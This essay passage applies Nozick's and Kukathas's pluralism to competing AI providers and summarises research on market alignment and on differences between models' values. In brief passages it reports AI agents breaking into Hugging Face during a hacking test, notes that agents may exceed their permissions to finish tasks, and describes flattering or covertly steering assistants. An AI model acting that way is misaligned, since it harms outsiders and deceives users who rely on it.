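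In his 2003 book, Kukathas admitted to anarchist sympathies but did not rule out every role for the state, according to Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005). He now goes further and wants no state at all, because he thinks even a minimal one aims to suppress diverse ideals, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notice of the *Cambridge Companion*.

The blogger at Natural Rights Libertarian thinks Kukathas has missed Nozick's point. Nozick argued earlier in the book that people who respected one another's rights would hire protection agencies, that one agency would come to dominate, and that it would grow into a minimal state without wronging anybody. If that is true, the bad behaviour of actual states is not an objection to the ideal one. But this reply depends on the theory of rights, which Nozick's utopian argument is supposed not to need, so Kukathas has the stronger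 argument here. Bader's point that the utopian argument sets no lower limit on the state also supports Kukathas.

The blogger is more convincing about anarchy itself. He knows of no territory where an orderly anarchy protects people's rights, and says that existing anarchies are violent and chaotic. Abolishing the state would also not remove the decisions that Kukathas dislikes. Somebody would still have to decide whether the young woman owes the money, and it might be the community she is leaving. A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2016), replying to Kukathas, argues that large associations are already in tension with liberty when there is a state in the background, and that this would get worse if they became the highest court of appeal. He thinks no arrangement can make people fully safe from both the local despot and the distant bureaucrat.

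This is a serious difficulty for a theory in which leaving is the main individual right. If a community stops its members from leaving, a stateless archipelago depends on neighbouring communities caring enough to intervene. Kukathas had an easier answer in 2003, when he still allowed for a peacekeeper.

### The exchange with Kymlicka

Kukathas worked out much of this view in an argument with the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, whose *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989) argued that liberals should give minority cultures certain rights to help them survive. *Uncertain Theoretical Foundations of Cultural Rights* (Spinner-Halev, 2016) explains Kymlicka's argument that most people's self-respect is tied to their culture and that they need a secure culture in which to make choices. For example, a law could protect an indigenous people's culture by stopping outsiders from buying up their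 land.

Kukathas argued in "Are There Any Cultural Rights?" (1992) that cultural groups have no rights beyond those their members already have as individuals. Groups form, merge and split, partly in response to what governments offer them. Their members also want different things, so whoever speaks for the group will in practice control any right it holds. For example, if a tribal council controls all land sales, the elders gain power over a young member who wants to sell a field and move to the city. Kukathas thinks it is enough that people are free to associate, live by their customs and leave. He adds that leaving requires a wider society that is open to those who go.

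Kymlicka (1992), in *The Rights of Minority Cultures*, answered that even with an open society outside, people have no substantial freedom to leave a community that has kept them illiterate or ignorant of the wider world. He also thought Kukathas had the dangers backwards. Kymlicka would protect a minority from the majority's decisions but not let it deny its own members basic liberties, whereas Kukathas would refuse the minority special protection and leave its leaders free to treat members almost as they pleased.

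In his rejoinder, "Cultural Rights Again", Kukathas said that he and Kymlicka start from different ideas of what liberalism is for. Kymlicka's rests on autonomy, the capacity to examine and revise one's way of life. Many minority cultures don't prize that capacity, and some regard it as a temptation. A theory that protects them only if they cultivate autonomy in their children makes becoming liberal a condition of protection.

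That is a fair criticism of Kymlicka, but it doesn't answer his point about ignorance. Someone can learn to read, do arithmetic and find out that other towns exist without learning to question everything her parents believe.

### Children who cannot leave

Suppose a strict but peaceful religious community teaches its children scripture in a language that outsiders don't speak. It teaches them no science, little arithmetic and no history but its own. Adults may leave whenever they like. Ruth, who is nineteen and grew up there, wants to leave. She has no qualifications, can't fill in a job application and knows nobody outside.

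Kukathas would not let the state change what a community teaches its children. In "Cultural Toleration" (1997), he lists raising children unschooled and illiterate among the practices his view permits. One reason is that what children should learn is itself a matter of conscience. The other is distrust of the state, because a misguided state can harm children in every community, not just one. Australian governments, for example, took Aboriginal children from their families for much of the twentieth century and said it was for the children's good.

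The history is a strong argument against letting officials take children away, but a weaker one against requiring that children learn to read. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to withdraw their children from school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. The Amish had accepted schooling up to that point, and their way of life has survived. Justice William Douglas objected in a partial dissent that the children should have a say too.

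His objection bears on Kukathas's theory. If the basic interest is in living by one's conscience, Ruth has that interest too, and her parents' beliefs don't settle what her own will require of her. Kukathas answers that she is free to leave at nineteen, because what a person would lose by leaving affects whether she will leave, not whether she is free to. That seems right about an executive who would forfeit a bonus by resigning, but it is much less convincing about Ruth, because the community created her difficulty when she was a child and had no right to leave. Critics such as the feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin therefore ask for a right to leave that people can actually use.

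Ruth at least knows she wants to leave. Her brother may never have heard of a life he would prefer, and his staying looks the same as that of a man who has considered the alternatives and is content.

Liberals disagree about such cases. *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* contrasts those who think any good life requires autonomy, and would have the state intervene, with those who think the state has no wrong to correct as long as people are able to leave. Kukathas belongs to the second group, but he requires very little for someone to count as able to leave. One can require more without making everyone autonomous. In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat share his aim of protecting conscience, and argue on that basis that a right to leave without coercion is insufficient unless people also have the capabilities to use it. This is the most damaging criticism of Kukathas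 because it relies only on a premise he accepts.

### Islands that people use

Most of the trouble in Ruth's case comes from her being born into the community. An adult who signs up for an AI system, by contrast, already has convictions to judge it by. If she drops it, she keeps her family, her language and her home. She can also use two systems at once, whereas she could live in only one closed community. Leaving providers alone is therefore easier to defend than leaving closed communities alone, at least for adult customers.

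But Kukathas's main reason for toleration is also weaker here. He tolerates illiberal groups because interference would make people act against their conscience. That reason applies fairly well to Magisterium AI, which people may build and use out of Catholic conviction. It hardly applies to a general assistant whose provider set its limits to avoid complaints and lawsuits, because a law that changed those limits need not violate anyone's conscience. The provider may still object on grounds of property or free speech, but then it is relying on the kind of rights that Nozick defends.

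An assistant's users are not much of an association, either. Members of a congregation know one another and maintain their rules by following them, whereas two subscribers to the same chatbot may share only a supplier, which can change the rules for both without asking.

A service can also recreate the hard case. Ruth's parents could buy their younger children an AI tutor that answers every question as the elders would and never mentions that anyone disagrees. The parents could cancel it at any time, but the children couldn't.

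## The argument carried over to AI providers

Nozick and Kukathas wrote about communities that people live in, and nobody seems to have published a full application of either theory to the companies that supply AI systems. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) comes closest, drawing on Nozick. It takes meta-utopia as the goal for a world with human-level AI and describes the idea as close to a consensus in several research communities concerned with AI's future. But Ramsahoye is thinking of cultures and states, so people in that world choose a society to live in rather than an AI assistant.

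In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at AI companies, propose that independent suppliers compete to sell sets of values that sit on top of a general AI model. They argue that knowledge of what makes a life good is scattered among people and places, so any central attempt to define it ends in paternalism or authoritarianism. Lehrer's case for morally diverse AI starts from Berlin's work. The argument from Nozick and Kukathas to a market in AI values is therefore a reconstruction, and should not be attributed in full to any of these writers.

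### The premises

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. People differ in their values, and people who share values weigh them differently.
2. Providers will offer AI systems with different values.
3. Users can compare these systems and leave one for another.
4. A user's choice of system mainly affects that user.
5. A few common rules, which do not impose contested values, are enough to secure premises 2 to 4.
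6. Therefore competing providers serve people better than one set of values chosen by a majority.

Bader points out that variety has no value of its own in Nozick's theory. The case for many providers therefore depends heavily on Premise 1, and so on how much people really disagree about AI values.

In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, a preprint from a health company, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) gave American adults ten scenarios that each set two of five values against each other: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one scenario, a user with little savings and no new job asks for a resignation letter after a bad day at work. Participants chose between an assistant that first goes through his savings and health insurance with him and one that simply writes the letter. Across the scenarios, 32.6 per cent of the 1,649 people in the final sample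 put safety first, 22.6 per cent honesty, 19.2 per cent autonomy, 18.1 per cent helpfulness and 7.6 per cent equity. Whichever value an official system put first, at least two thirds of these people would have preferred a different one.

The disagreement is milder than that sounds. On average, participants gave the five values nearly equal weight, and those who put safety first favoured it over their second choice by only about eight percentage points. People also changed their answer about a fifth of the time when they saw the same two options in reverse order. The researchers attributed this to indifference, since people took longer over those choices. People who are nearly indifferent between two values would lose little under a compromise.

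Premise 2 looks weaker, because none of the 23 AI models that Mitic and colleagues tested put autonomy or helpfulness first. Premise 3 assumes that users know what they are choosing and can leave without losing too much, and premise 5 assumes that a small state can keep the market open.

Someone could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion, because it depends on two further assumptions. The first is that people are well served when they get what they judge best, which anyone who thinks there is a correct answer about whether to tell comforting lies will deny. The second is that a majority would impose a single set of values, but a majority could approve several. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of randomly selected citizens that would choose a small set of constitutions. A developer would have to adopt one of them to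 win federal contracts, but could refuse and still sell to everyone else.

Variety doesn't require competition. *A Thousand AI Constitutions* argues that each leading lab should build many AIs with different constitutions, partly to gain political legitimacy and avoid locking in one set of values. Users of a single company could then choose among values, but only those the company agreed to supply.

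Voting can sometimes satisfy more people than the market does. The largest majority Mitic and colleagues found in any scenario was 74 per cent, for autonomy in a case about satire, yet most of the AI models chose the other option. Users may be able to change that with instructions, but a vote on the default would have given more people what they wanted.

### Providers in place of associations

In the AI version of the argument, providers correspond to associations, users to members, and the law to the framework. An assistant's priorities and limits are like a community's rules, and cancelling a subscription is like moving away.

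Nozick's definition of stability carries over surprisingly well to AI providers. A provider is unstable only if some of its users would rather have another assistant that could itself survive. Almost everyone would prefer an excellent assistant that was free, private and unlimited, but this doesn't make a paid assistant unstable, because no provider could afford to run the free one for long, just as nobody else would stay in a world where you were king.

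The match between members and users is worse. Ana, Ben and Chloe could each bargain for a share because the other two would lose something if that person left. A subscriber who leaves costs the provider only one monthly fee, so she can accept or refuse the terms but can't negotiate them. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest restoring membership by having professional bodies, local communities and other groups write their own norms into a layer over a general model. Any part of a group could copy that layer and split off. In the commercial version, a parent might buy a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity.

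The association would then be the charity or the cooperative, which is much closer to what Nozick had in mind, but it would depend on whoever made the underlying model. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Anthropic's constitution ranks the company's instructions above those of operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, and ranks operators above users. A homeschooling charity that built on Claude would be an operator, ranking below Anthropic and above its families.

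People can also use several assistants at once, which makes them easier to satisfy because no single provider has to get all their priorities right. A Catholic can ask Magisterium AI about doctrine and a general assistant about tax. Using several assistants also makes dissatisfaction harder to see, since someone who dislikes an assistant's moral advice may keep paying for its help with spreadsheets.

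An assistant is also much less than a way of life. Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Taylor could not have shared a utopia, but they could have used the same assistant to look up train times. Pluralism matters only where their values would lead them to want different answers, and such cases may be becoming more common. Stanger (2026) argues in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* that AI is becoming the lens through which citizens read, deliberate, remember and decide, and that the people inside AI ecosystems "have no exit and no voice". If Stanger is right, AI providers are more like Nozick's communities, but their users lack the freedom to leave that his argument depends on.

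Finally, people often use an assistant that someone else chose. A bank buys one for its staff, and a school buys one for its pupils. Pluralists can say that the employee joined the bank and may leave it, but *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), a lecture by the philosopher Seth Lazar, argues that a decision to stay gives a ruler authority only if the person had reasonable alternatives. A programmer with three job offers has reasonable alternatives, but a cashier in a small town may not, and the law requires the pupil to attend school. Using a different assistant at home doesn't help the cashier if the one at work writes her appraisal. Premise 3 therefore applies to buyers, and to users only when they buy the assistant themselves.

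### Four assistants

A religious assistant such as Magisterium AI is the easiest case for the pluralist. A divorced man who asks it whether he may remarry may dislike the answer, but he asked for the Church's view. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that a user authorises to align his actions with his deeper aims from goals that others define for him. A secular majority might require the assistant to add a secular opinion, and a Catholic majority might require every assistant to give the Church's answer, but the market imposes neither requirement. The man's former wife and any new partner have an interest in what he decides, but they would have the same interest if he had asked a priest.

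The case becomes harder when a community allows its members no other assistant. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote part of Ramsahoye's article, calls this the symmetry problem, because the filters and closed borders that protect a culture from outside influence also trap its members and keep them from learning about alternatives.

Suppose a party's supporters build an assistant that argues their side of every question. Lehrer would allow it, however offensive its views, as long as it stayed within the law. If the assistant is open about its politics, its users get what they chose, as the readers of a party newspaper do. They may then vote differently, which affects everyone. But if that counts as harm to others, so does every sermon and editorial, and premise 4 would leave people almost nothing to choose for themselves. The pluralist has to hold that open persuasion is not harm, and most liberals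 would agree. A democracy may still lose something if each side consults its own assistant, but that is a separate worry about the public culture that citizens share.

A flattering assistant is more troubling because its users don't want to leave. A man asks whether he should put his savings into a restaurant. One assistant lists the ways restaurants fail, and another calls the plan inspired. He keeps using the second and comes to expect agreement. Bader says that comparing associations makes sense only if people's preferences stay fixed, because otherwise the standard of comparison changes with them. The flattering assistant changes the man's standard, so his loyalty is poor evidence that it serves him well.

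Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, calls the harm people do to their own future "internalities". He thinks AI "choice engines", which the law might authorise or even require, could help people overcome ignorance and bias while leaving them free to choose. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects that even a liberal choice engine steers people towards choices they would not have made on their own, and that letting them opt out doesn't make this acceptable. Market pluralists may like that conclusion, but it also undermines the main defence of an AI that flatters its users, which is that they can cancel whenever they like. If the freedom to opt out doesn't excuse steering people for their own good, it can hardly excuse steering them for the provider's profit.

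The better pluralist answer is that people can choose in advance an assistant that holds them to their long-term aims. Laukkonen and colleagues want everyone to have this option. It helps people who know they are vulnerable to flattery. For others, a general rule against flattery might work better, since people can see the danger more clearly when they vote on a rule than when they are being flattered. But the rule would have to distinguish flattery from encouragement, and people weigh kindness against candour differently.

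An "imperialist" assistant is built to spread its maker's views. Nozick's imperialists are ready to use force, but a provider can't usually force anyone to subscribe, so it has to rely on influence. A provider that is open about this purpose is a missionary in Nozick's terms, and his framework allows missionaries. But suppose a company sells a homework helper as neutral, and it leans slightly towards the owner's religion whenever a question allows. Ramsahoye describes gradual steering of this kind, which people don't notice and experience as voluntary. It is neither open persuasion nor force. The simplest response is to treat it as fraud, because the company has misdescribed its product. A rule against that need not take a position on religion.

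Disclosing an assistant's purpose would not be enough if people still couldn't resist its influence. Ramsahoye wants the framework to contain expansionist cultures, and says it may have to exclude or even eliminate them if the means of spreading ideas outrun the defences against those ideas. Someone would then have to decide which creeds were too expansionist, and Christianity and Islam could both be candidates because they seek converts. Excluding or eliminating cultures would damage pluralism more than most missionaries could. Laukkonen and colleagues observe that even ordinary assistants already push back on requests and mildly scold users, which slowly changes users' norms.

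### People who never chose the provider

In all four cases, the people most affected are usually the users themselves. But premise 4 fails when a user's actions affect someone else. The physician who gave the wrong dose can choose an assistant that urges him to tell the patient, or one that tells him to call a lawyer first. The patient doesn't know about the error, and she can't cancel a subscription because she isn't a customer of either provider.

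Competition tends to make this worse, because providers earn their money from users and so have a reason to side with them. Many physicians would choose the assistant that favours disclosure, out of conscience or because a cover-up could end their careers. But the market responds to what physicians want, so the patient benefits only if they want what is good for her. The same is true when a landlord screens tenants with an AI system or an employer uses one to sort job applications. A rejected tenant can look for another landlord, but she can't switch to a different system for judging her application. Lazar argues that staying gives a ruler authority only when there are reasonable alternatives. If so, a provider has no such authority over the tenant, because she never joined.

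The theory barely covers her case. Bader's requirement that continued membership in an association be voluntary protects members, but it does nothing about the effects of one association on another. Everyone in a town may consider it the best home available to them even though smoke from the next town drifts over it.

Users' freedom to go elsewhere also weakens any limits that providers set to protect outsiders. If nine assistants refuse to help a man find out where his former wife has moved but a tenth agrees, the nine refusals have not protected her. An assistant that declines to write a gambling advertisement keeps its user's conscience clear whatever its rivals do, but a refusal meant to protect someone else works only if nearly all providers share it.

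AI agents, systems that act on computers, can harm people even when no user wants them to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published a report in August. Hugging Face had not chosen these agents and could not opt out of them. It also made no difference how OpenAI's customers weighed safety against autonomy, because the agents were not working for a customer.

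*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) suggests a different way to protect people like the tenant. It argues that AI pluralism takes more than many outputs or many users, and that it is stronger when the communities a system affects help define the criteria for judging it. Tenants might help decide what a screening system may count against an applicant, which would give them some voice in a system they cannot exit. It would also limit the landlord's choice, because providers might not be allowed to sell the system he wants.

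### How much a ban on harm has to cover

Pluralists can reply that the framework already bans harm to outsiders. Nozick's central authority stops communities from invading one another, and breaking into a company's computers is a crime whatever software does it. Lehrer adds that laws on civil rights, consumer protection and injury liability already bind institutions whether they act through people or machines, so a lender or hospital can't escape responsibility by blaming its AI. Where AI creates a new danger, he would accept new rules aimed narrowly at that harm.

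On this reading, premise 4 is that once the law has dealt with harm to others, the choices left to users mainly affect themselves. This is compatible with AI systems affecting outsiders. The reply is fair, and it would cover the break-in at Hugging Face. But a ban on everything harmful could leave users very little to choose, so the strength of the reply depends on how much the law has to ban.

Liability usually applies after the damage is done. That may be enough when a hospital can compensate one patient, but not when the harm is too large to repay or too widely spread for anyone to sue. The law then has to require tests or limits before a system goes on sale. Libertarians can accept some of this. Earlier in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick allows a ban on activities that only risk harming others, if the people it disadvantages receive compensation. But what an AI system refuses to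 do is part of its values, so a law that requires certain refusals sets some values for every provider.

Lehrer hopes to avoid this by distinguishing what AI systems do from what they appear to think. The distinction works well for an assistant that defends an offensive opinion, but less well for an agent. An agent that puts finishing its task above staying within its permissions will sometimes exceed them, and a regulator who wants to prevent that has to care about the agent's priorities.

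People also disagree about what counts as harm. If the law requires physicians' AI assistants to press for disclosure, it puts medical ethics above the lawyer's duty of confidentiality. If the law doesn't settle the question, the patient may never learn what happened to her. A landlord may see his screening system as ordinary caution, while the tenants it rejects call it discrimination. Kukathas's peacekeeper had the same difficulty with the disputed well.

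A narrow ban on force, theft and fraud stays close to Nozick's minimal state and leaves the tenant with little protection. A wider ban that also covers discrimination, invasions of privacy and dangerous professional advice protects her better but settles contested questions for everyone. Lehrer has already moved towards the wider ban by accepting civil-rights and privacy law and, for some systems, professional codes. Those rules may well be right, but they are not neutral between ways of life, and legislatures or professional bodies, rather than customers, make them.

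Premise 4 is therefore true of some uses of AI and false of others, even for the same assistant. One system can help a man write his resignation letter and help a landlord judge his application for a flat. There is a good case for letting the market decide how much the system should question his resignation, but a much weaker case for letting it decide how the system should treat him as an applicant. As people move from asking assistants for advice to having agents act for them, more of what AI systems do will affect people who never chose them, and the law will have to settle more of these systems' values.

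## What competition between providers can be shown to deliver

Even for choices that mainly affect the user, market pluralists have to show that competition serves her well. AI companies have their own aims, such as revenue, influence and avoiding trouble with regulators. If no company shares a user's aims, her freedom to choose might only let her pick which one works against her. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a user who can choose among several self-interested providers does about as well as if one of them wanted exactly what she wants.

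### When providers' biases cancel

In the model, a user must choose an action, such as a doctor choosing a treatment, and the best choice depends on facts she only partly knows. Each provider has relevant information but also has preferences about what she does. The providers move first, each committing to an AI model that converses in a fixed way. The user learns how every AI model behaves, uses the models as skilfully as possible, and then acts.

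Collina and colleagues write everyone's preferences as numbers between 0 and 1. The function u(a, y) is the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and U₁ to Uₖ are the values that the k providers put on the same outcome. The market alignment condition holds with error ε if, for every action a and all possible facts y,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The weights w₁ to wₖ are zero or more and add up to 1. The constant c corrects a mix that is too high or too low by the same amount everywhere. The condition requires that some weighted mix of the providers' preferences, after this correction, comes within ε of the user's. No single provider's preferences have to be close to hers, and nobody has to know the weights or compute the mix.

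Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with drug companies that sponsor medical AI systems. Suppose the makers of drugs A and B each supply a model to doctors. Both makers want patients to do well, but each adds 0.2 to the value of a prescription for its own drug. A third drug, C, is an old one whose maker supplies no model. For a particular patient, the values might be these:

| Drug | Value to the doctor | Value to A's maker | Value to B's maker | Average of the two makers |
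|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If A and B are the only drugs, the makers' average is 0.1 too high for both, so subtracting 0.1 gives the doctor's values exactly and ε is 0. Adding drug C raises ε to 0.05, because the average is already right for C. The best constant is then −0.05, which leaves A and B 0.05 too high and C 0.05 too low. No other weights give a smaller ε.

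The theorem guarantees the user at least what she would get from a single provider whose preferences exactly match hers, minus 2ε. With two drugs, then, the doctor loses nothing by having only biased advisers, but with three she could lose up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which no provider can gain by changing its model while the others keep theirs. Suppose the doctor's payoff were more than 2ε below what an ideal provider would give her. If either maker switched to the ideal provider's model, she would choose it, and the result would be the same whichever maker switched. In equilibrium neither maker would gain from the switch, so a weighted average of their payoffs would not rise. That average matches the doctor's payoff to within ε both before and after the switch, so she would gain at most 2ε, which contradicts the supposition.

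This is a worst case, and the doctor in the example does better if she picks one model after comparing them. Suppose the model she uses recommends drug A to some patients who need C. B's maker could offer the same model with those recommendations corrected, and she would switch to it. B's maker would want to do this because it cares about patients and has no special interest in drug A. A's maker could correct bad recommendations of drug B for the same reason, and C's maker doesn't need to take part.

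Competition doesn't correct a bias that the makers share. Suppose each adds 0.2 to the value of any prescription, and some patients would do best with rest. For these patients, rest is worth 0.7 to the doctor and either drug is worth 0.6, but she can't tell them apart from patients who need a drug. Both makers value the prescription at 0.8, so neither will offer a model that recommends rest. The bias shows up in the condition, since ε is now 0.1, but adding more makers with the same bias wouldn't help.

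### Three kinds of user

The 2ε guarantee applies most directly to a user who tries the models and then signs up with one provider, much as a hospital or firm might when buying an AI system. In this case, Collina and colleagues need no further assumption about what the provider or user knows.

A user who consults every model before each decision gets the same guarantee, but only if an ideal provider could lead her to the action she would choose with everybody's information combined. The guarantee also requires providers to take account of one another. Collina and colleagues imagine a judge who hears from a prosecutor who always prefers conviction and a defence lawyer who always prefers acquittal. The two lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's, and two-thirds of defendants are guilty. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would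 convict anyway, and the defence lawyer presents half the guilty as innocent. The judge then does no better than she would by convicting everyone without a hearing.

The remaining result covers a less calculating user, who honestly reports her beliefs at each turn and is more likely to choose better options, but doesn't always choose the best. The proof assumes that her information and the providers' overlap, so that learning one makes the other less useful. Her guarantee is weaker because it subtracts further amounts for her imprecise choices and for errors in what she learns. A longer conversation reduces those errors, but very slowly, and doesn't make her choices more precise. For a choice among three drugs, the formula guarantees nothing until the conversation has lasted more than 10¹⁷ rounds. Real conversations may converge far sooner, but the theorem gives little reason to expect that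 ordinary users are safe.

### Tests on moral judgments, films and polls

Whether real preferences meet the market alignment condition is an empirical question. To test this for moral judgments, Collina and colleagues used 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. They told GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, to judge like an ordinary person with common sense and to score each action from 0 (wrong) to 100 (right). These scores stood in for the user's preferences. They then had another model reword the instructions in 100 ways, and treated each version as a provider that had tried to match the user's preferences and done so with slight errors.

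The best weighted mix of the 100 had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single version. On MovieLens, a set of film ratings, the target was the average rating from real viewers, and the mix reduced the error by about 71 per cent. A simple average did worse there than the best single version, so the weights matter. Collina and colleagues got similar results when they started from distinct characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a fan of action films.

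The moral test is weaker evidence than it appears. The "user" was GPT-4.1 mini with one set of instructions, and most of the "providers" were the same model with paraphrases of those instructions, so a mix of them should come close to matching the user. The errors of separate companies with different commercial interests might not average out so well. The film test's target comes from real people, but it is an average rating, not any one person's taste.

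Collina and colleagues ran a more realistic test on OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew Research Center surveys. They took the answers of 50 randomly chosen people per survey, on subjects such as gender, race and climate, and tried to approximate each person with a mix of nine language models. The best mix consistently came closer than the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models. But all these tests measured the average error, while the theorem depends on the largest error over every action and state of the facts. A mix could match someone on 95 of 100 questions and still be badly wrong on the five that matter most to her.

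They also simulated the competition itself in small artificial markets with up to six providers. The user never did worse than the theorem guarantees, though in some markets she did no better. Adding a second provider usually improved her results markedly, which is encouraging for a market with only a few large companies. We can't infer from these simulations how much six real companies would differ.

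### Many users, and one model for all of them

Pluralism is an answer to disagreement among users, so a theoretical model with a single user can't settle a question about it. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users with different preferences and compares two kinds of market. In one, providers can personalise their models for each user, as assistants with accounts and memory can. In the other, each provider offers everyone the same model, as with an open-weight model that anyone can download.

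Because providers may now know different things, the benchmark becomes what a user would get from a provider who has exactly her preferences but knows only what every provider knows. If one provider has data on drugs A and B and another has data on B and C, the benchmark provider has data only on B. This is a modest standard, since the best-informed provider might be able to do much more for her.

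The new condition, weak market alignment, requires each provider's payoff to be a sum of separate amounts, one for each user's actions. It also requires each user's preferences to be close to a weighted mix of the providers' amounts for her. When providers personalise, every user then gets her benchmark in every equilibrium, minus a term for the approximation error. The proof applies the earlier one to one user at a time. If a user got less than the guaranteed amount, some provider could gain by improving its offer to her without changing what anyone else receives. The condition has to hold only for some group of providers, so a new company with bad motives can't remove the guarantee.

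With one model for everyone, the same condition is not enough. Collina and colleagues prove this with an abstract game, which can be illustrated with two political campaigns as the providers, each with a chatbot. A northern and a southern voter don't know which of ten polling stations is open. A voter gets 0.9 for going to the open station, 0 for going to a closed one and 0.1 for staying at home. A random guess is worth 0.09 on average, so a voter without information stays at home.

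The northern campaign wants the northern voter to vote, but it cares three times as much about keeping the southern voter at home. The southern campaign has the opposite preferences. If a chatbot must give everyone the same answer, naming the polling station sends both voters out, and each campaign would rather have both at home. Neither chatbot names the station, and each voter gets 0.1. If the chatbots can personalise their answers, each campaign tells its own voter where to go, and both voters get 0.9. Both campaigns are worse off than if neither had named the station, but neither can stop the other from doing so.

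Providers who offer a single model serve everyone if they satisfy strong market alignment, which requires each provider's payoff to be close to a weighted mix of the users' payoffs, so every provider must already want some of its users to do well. Even then, the proof needs an extra assumption, such as that one way of conversing, for example telling everyone everything, is best for all users at once. The guarantee is also fragile. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which a provider serves its only user perfectly until a second user arrives whom it wants to keep ignorant. The provider then stops informing both users, and the first user's payoff falls from 1 to two thirds.

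Under personalisation, then, providers need different aims, but their products need not have different values. A Catholic and an atheist could use the same company's assistant and each get what they would want, because if the company neglected either one, a rival would win that user over. This differs from Nozick's picture, in which people sort themselves into communities. It also requires each provider to know a lot about each user. A company that knows a user well is better placed to influence her (see the next section).

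### How well the models cover different groups

Collina and colleagues also tested their conditions for many users on polling data, using Pew surveys on gender and health (2017) and on the economy and democracy (2021). They treated demographic groups as users and language models as providers. A mix of models matched each group's answers better than the best single model or a simple average did, and adding more models brought diminishing gains.

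Some groups remained harder to match than others. The hardest political group was consistently the very conservative. The hardest religious group was Protestants in the 2017 survey and agnostics in the 2021 survey. The hardest income group in 2021 was people with incomes of $100,000 or more, so the models don't simply fit the rich best. The error for the hardest groups was 5 to 20 per cent above the average for their category. Mormons and Jews depended heavily on particular models, which suggests they would lose more than most groups if one provider left the market.

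Strong market alignment fitted the data less well, with errors about 30 to 40 per cent larger than for the weak condition. The guarantee for a single shared model also multiplies the error by a factor that is large when no provider gives much weight to a group. For political groups, this factor was about 7 for the best single model and over 10,000 for the worst. Adding one or two more models greatly reduced it. Even with a factor of 7, an error of 0.01 would allow a loss of 0.14. The exercise can't show that real competition would work this way, because the models answered survey questions and did not compete.

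Personalisation doesn't fully remove the problem of weight, because weak market alignment also assumes that every user matters at least a little to some provider. That may not be true of users who are too poor to be worth serving.

### How far providers' values differ

All these guarantees depend on providers having different aims, so that their biases can cancel out. Nobody seems to have measured AI companies' aims directly, but several research groups have compared the companies' models.

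The best evidence that models differ comes from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They used AI models to write more than 400,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, someone about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and had another model score how far each answer favoured or opposed each value. Of about 300,000 distinct scenarios, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced it among most of them.

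Some of these differences depended on which company made the model. Claude models consistently put ethical responsibility first, Google's Gemini favoured emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok favoured efficiency. The companies differed less clearly on social equity, personal growth and business effectiveness.

But Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to provoke disagreement, so the totals don't show how often models differ in ordinary use. Models from the same company also disagreed. After the researchers filtered out near-duplicates, 43,960 scenarios showed high disagreement among all twelve models, and 26,295 showed high disagreement among OpenAI's five, which are all trained towards the same published Model Spec. A customer who chooses a company for its values may therefore find that its next model has different ones.

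OpenAI's written standard leaves room for different readings. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. When Zhang and colleagues had other models check the response against the standard, OpenAI's o3 rated it compliant and Claude 4 Sonnet rated it noncompliant. Some of the variety in today's market is probably an accidental result of unclear instructions. In the theory, accidental variety can still help a user, since errors cancel whatever their cause, but she can't count on it to last.

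*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) analysed the moral judgments a range of models made when describing prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Models from different parts of the world differed, and American models differed from one another over progressive values. The researchers conclude that a model's ideology appears to reflect its creators' worldview. Yet the same model also gave different judgments in different languages, which its creators' worldview can't easily explain. The regional differences help someone choosing an assistant only if she can use foreign models.

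Other researchers think models are alarmingly similar. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models requests that have many good answers. They measured how close the answers were in meaning by turning each into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 71 to 82 per cent. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the answers called it a river.

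Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that Jiang and colleagues lacked a proper comparison. Answers to the same request resemble one another just because they share a subject and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so the bottom of Jiang and colleagues' range is about what one would expect from models that offer different ideas. Some excess similarity remained, since same-request pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

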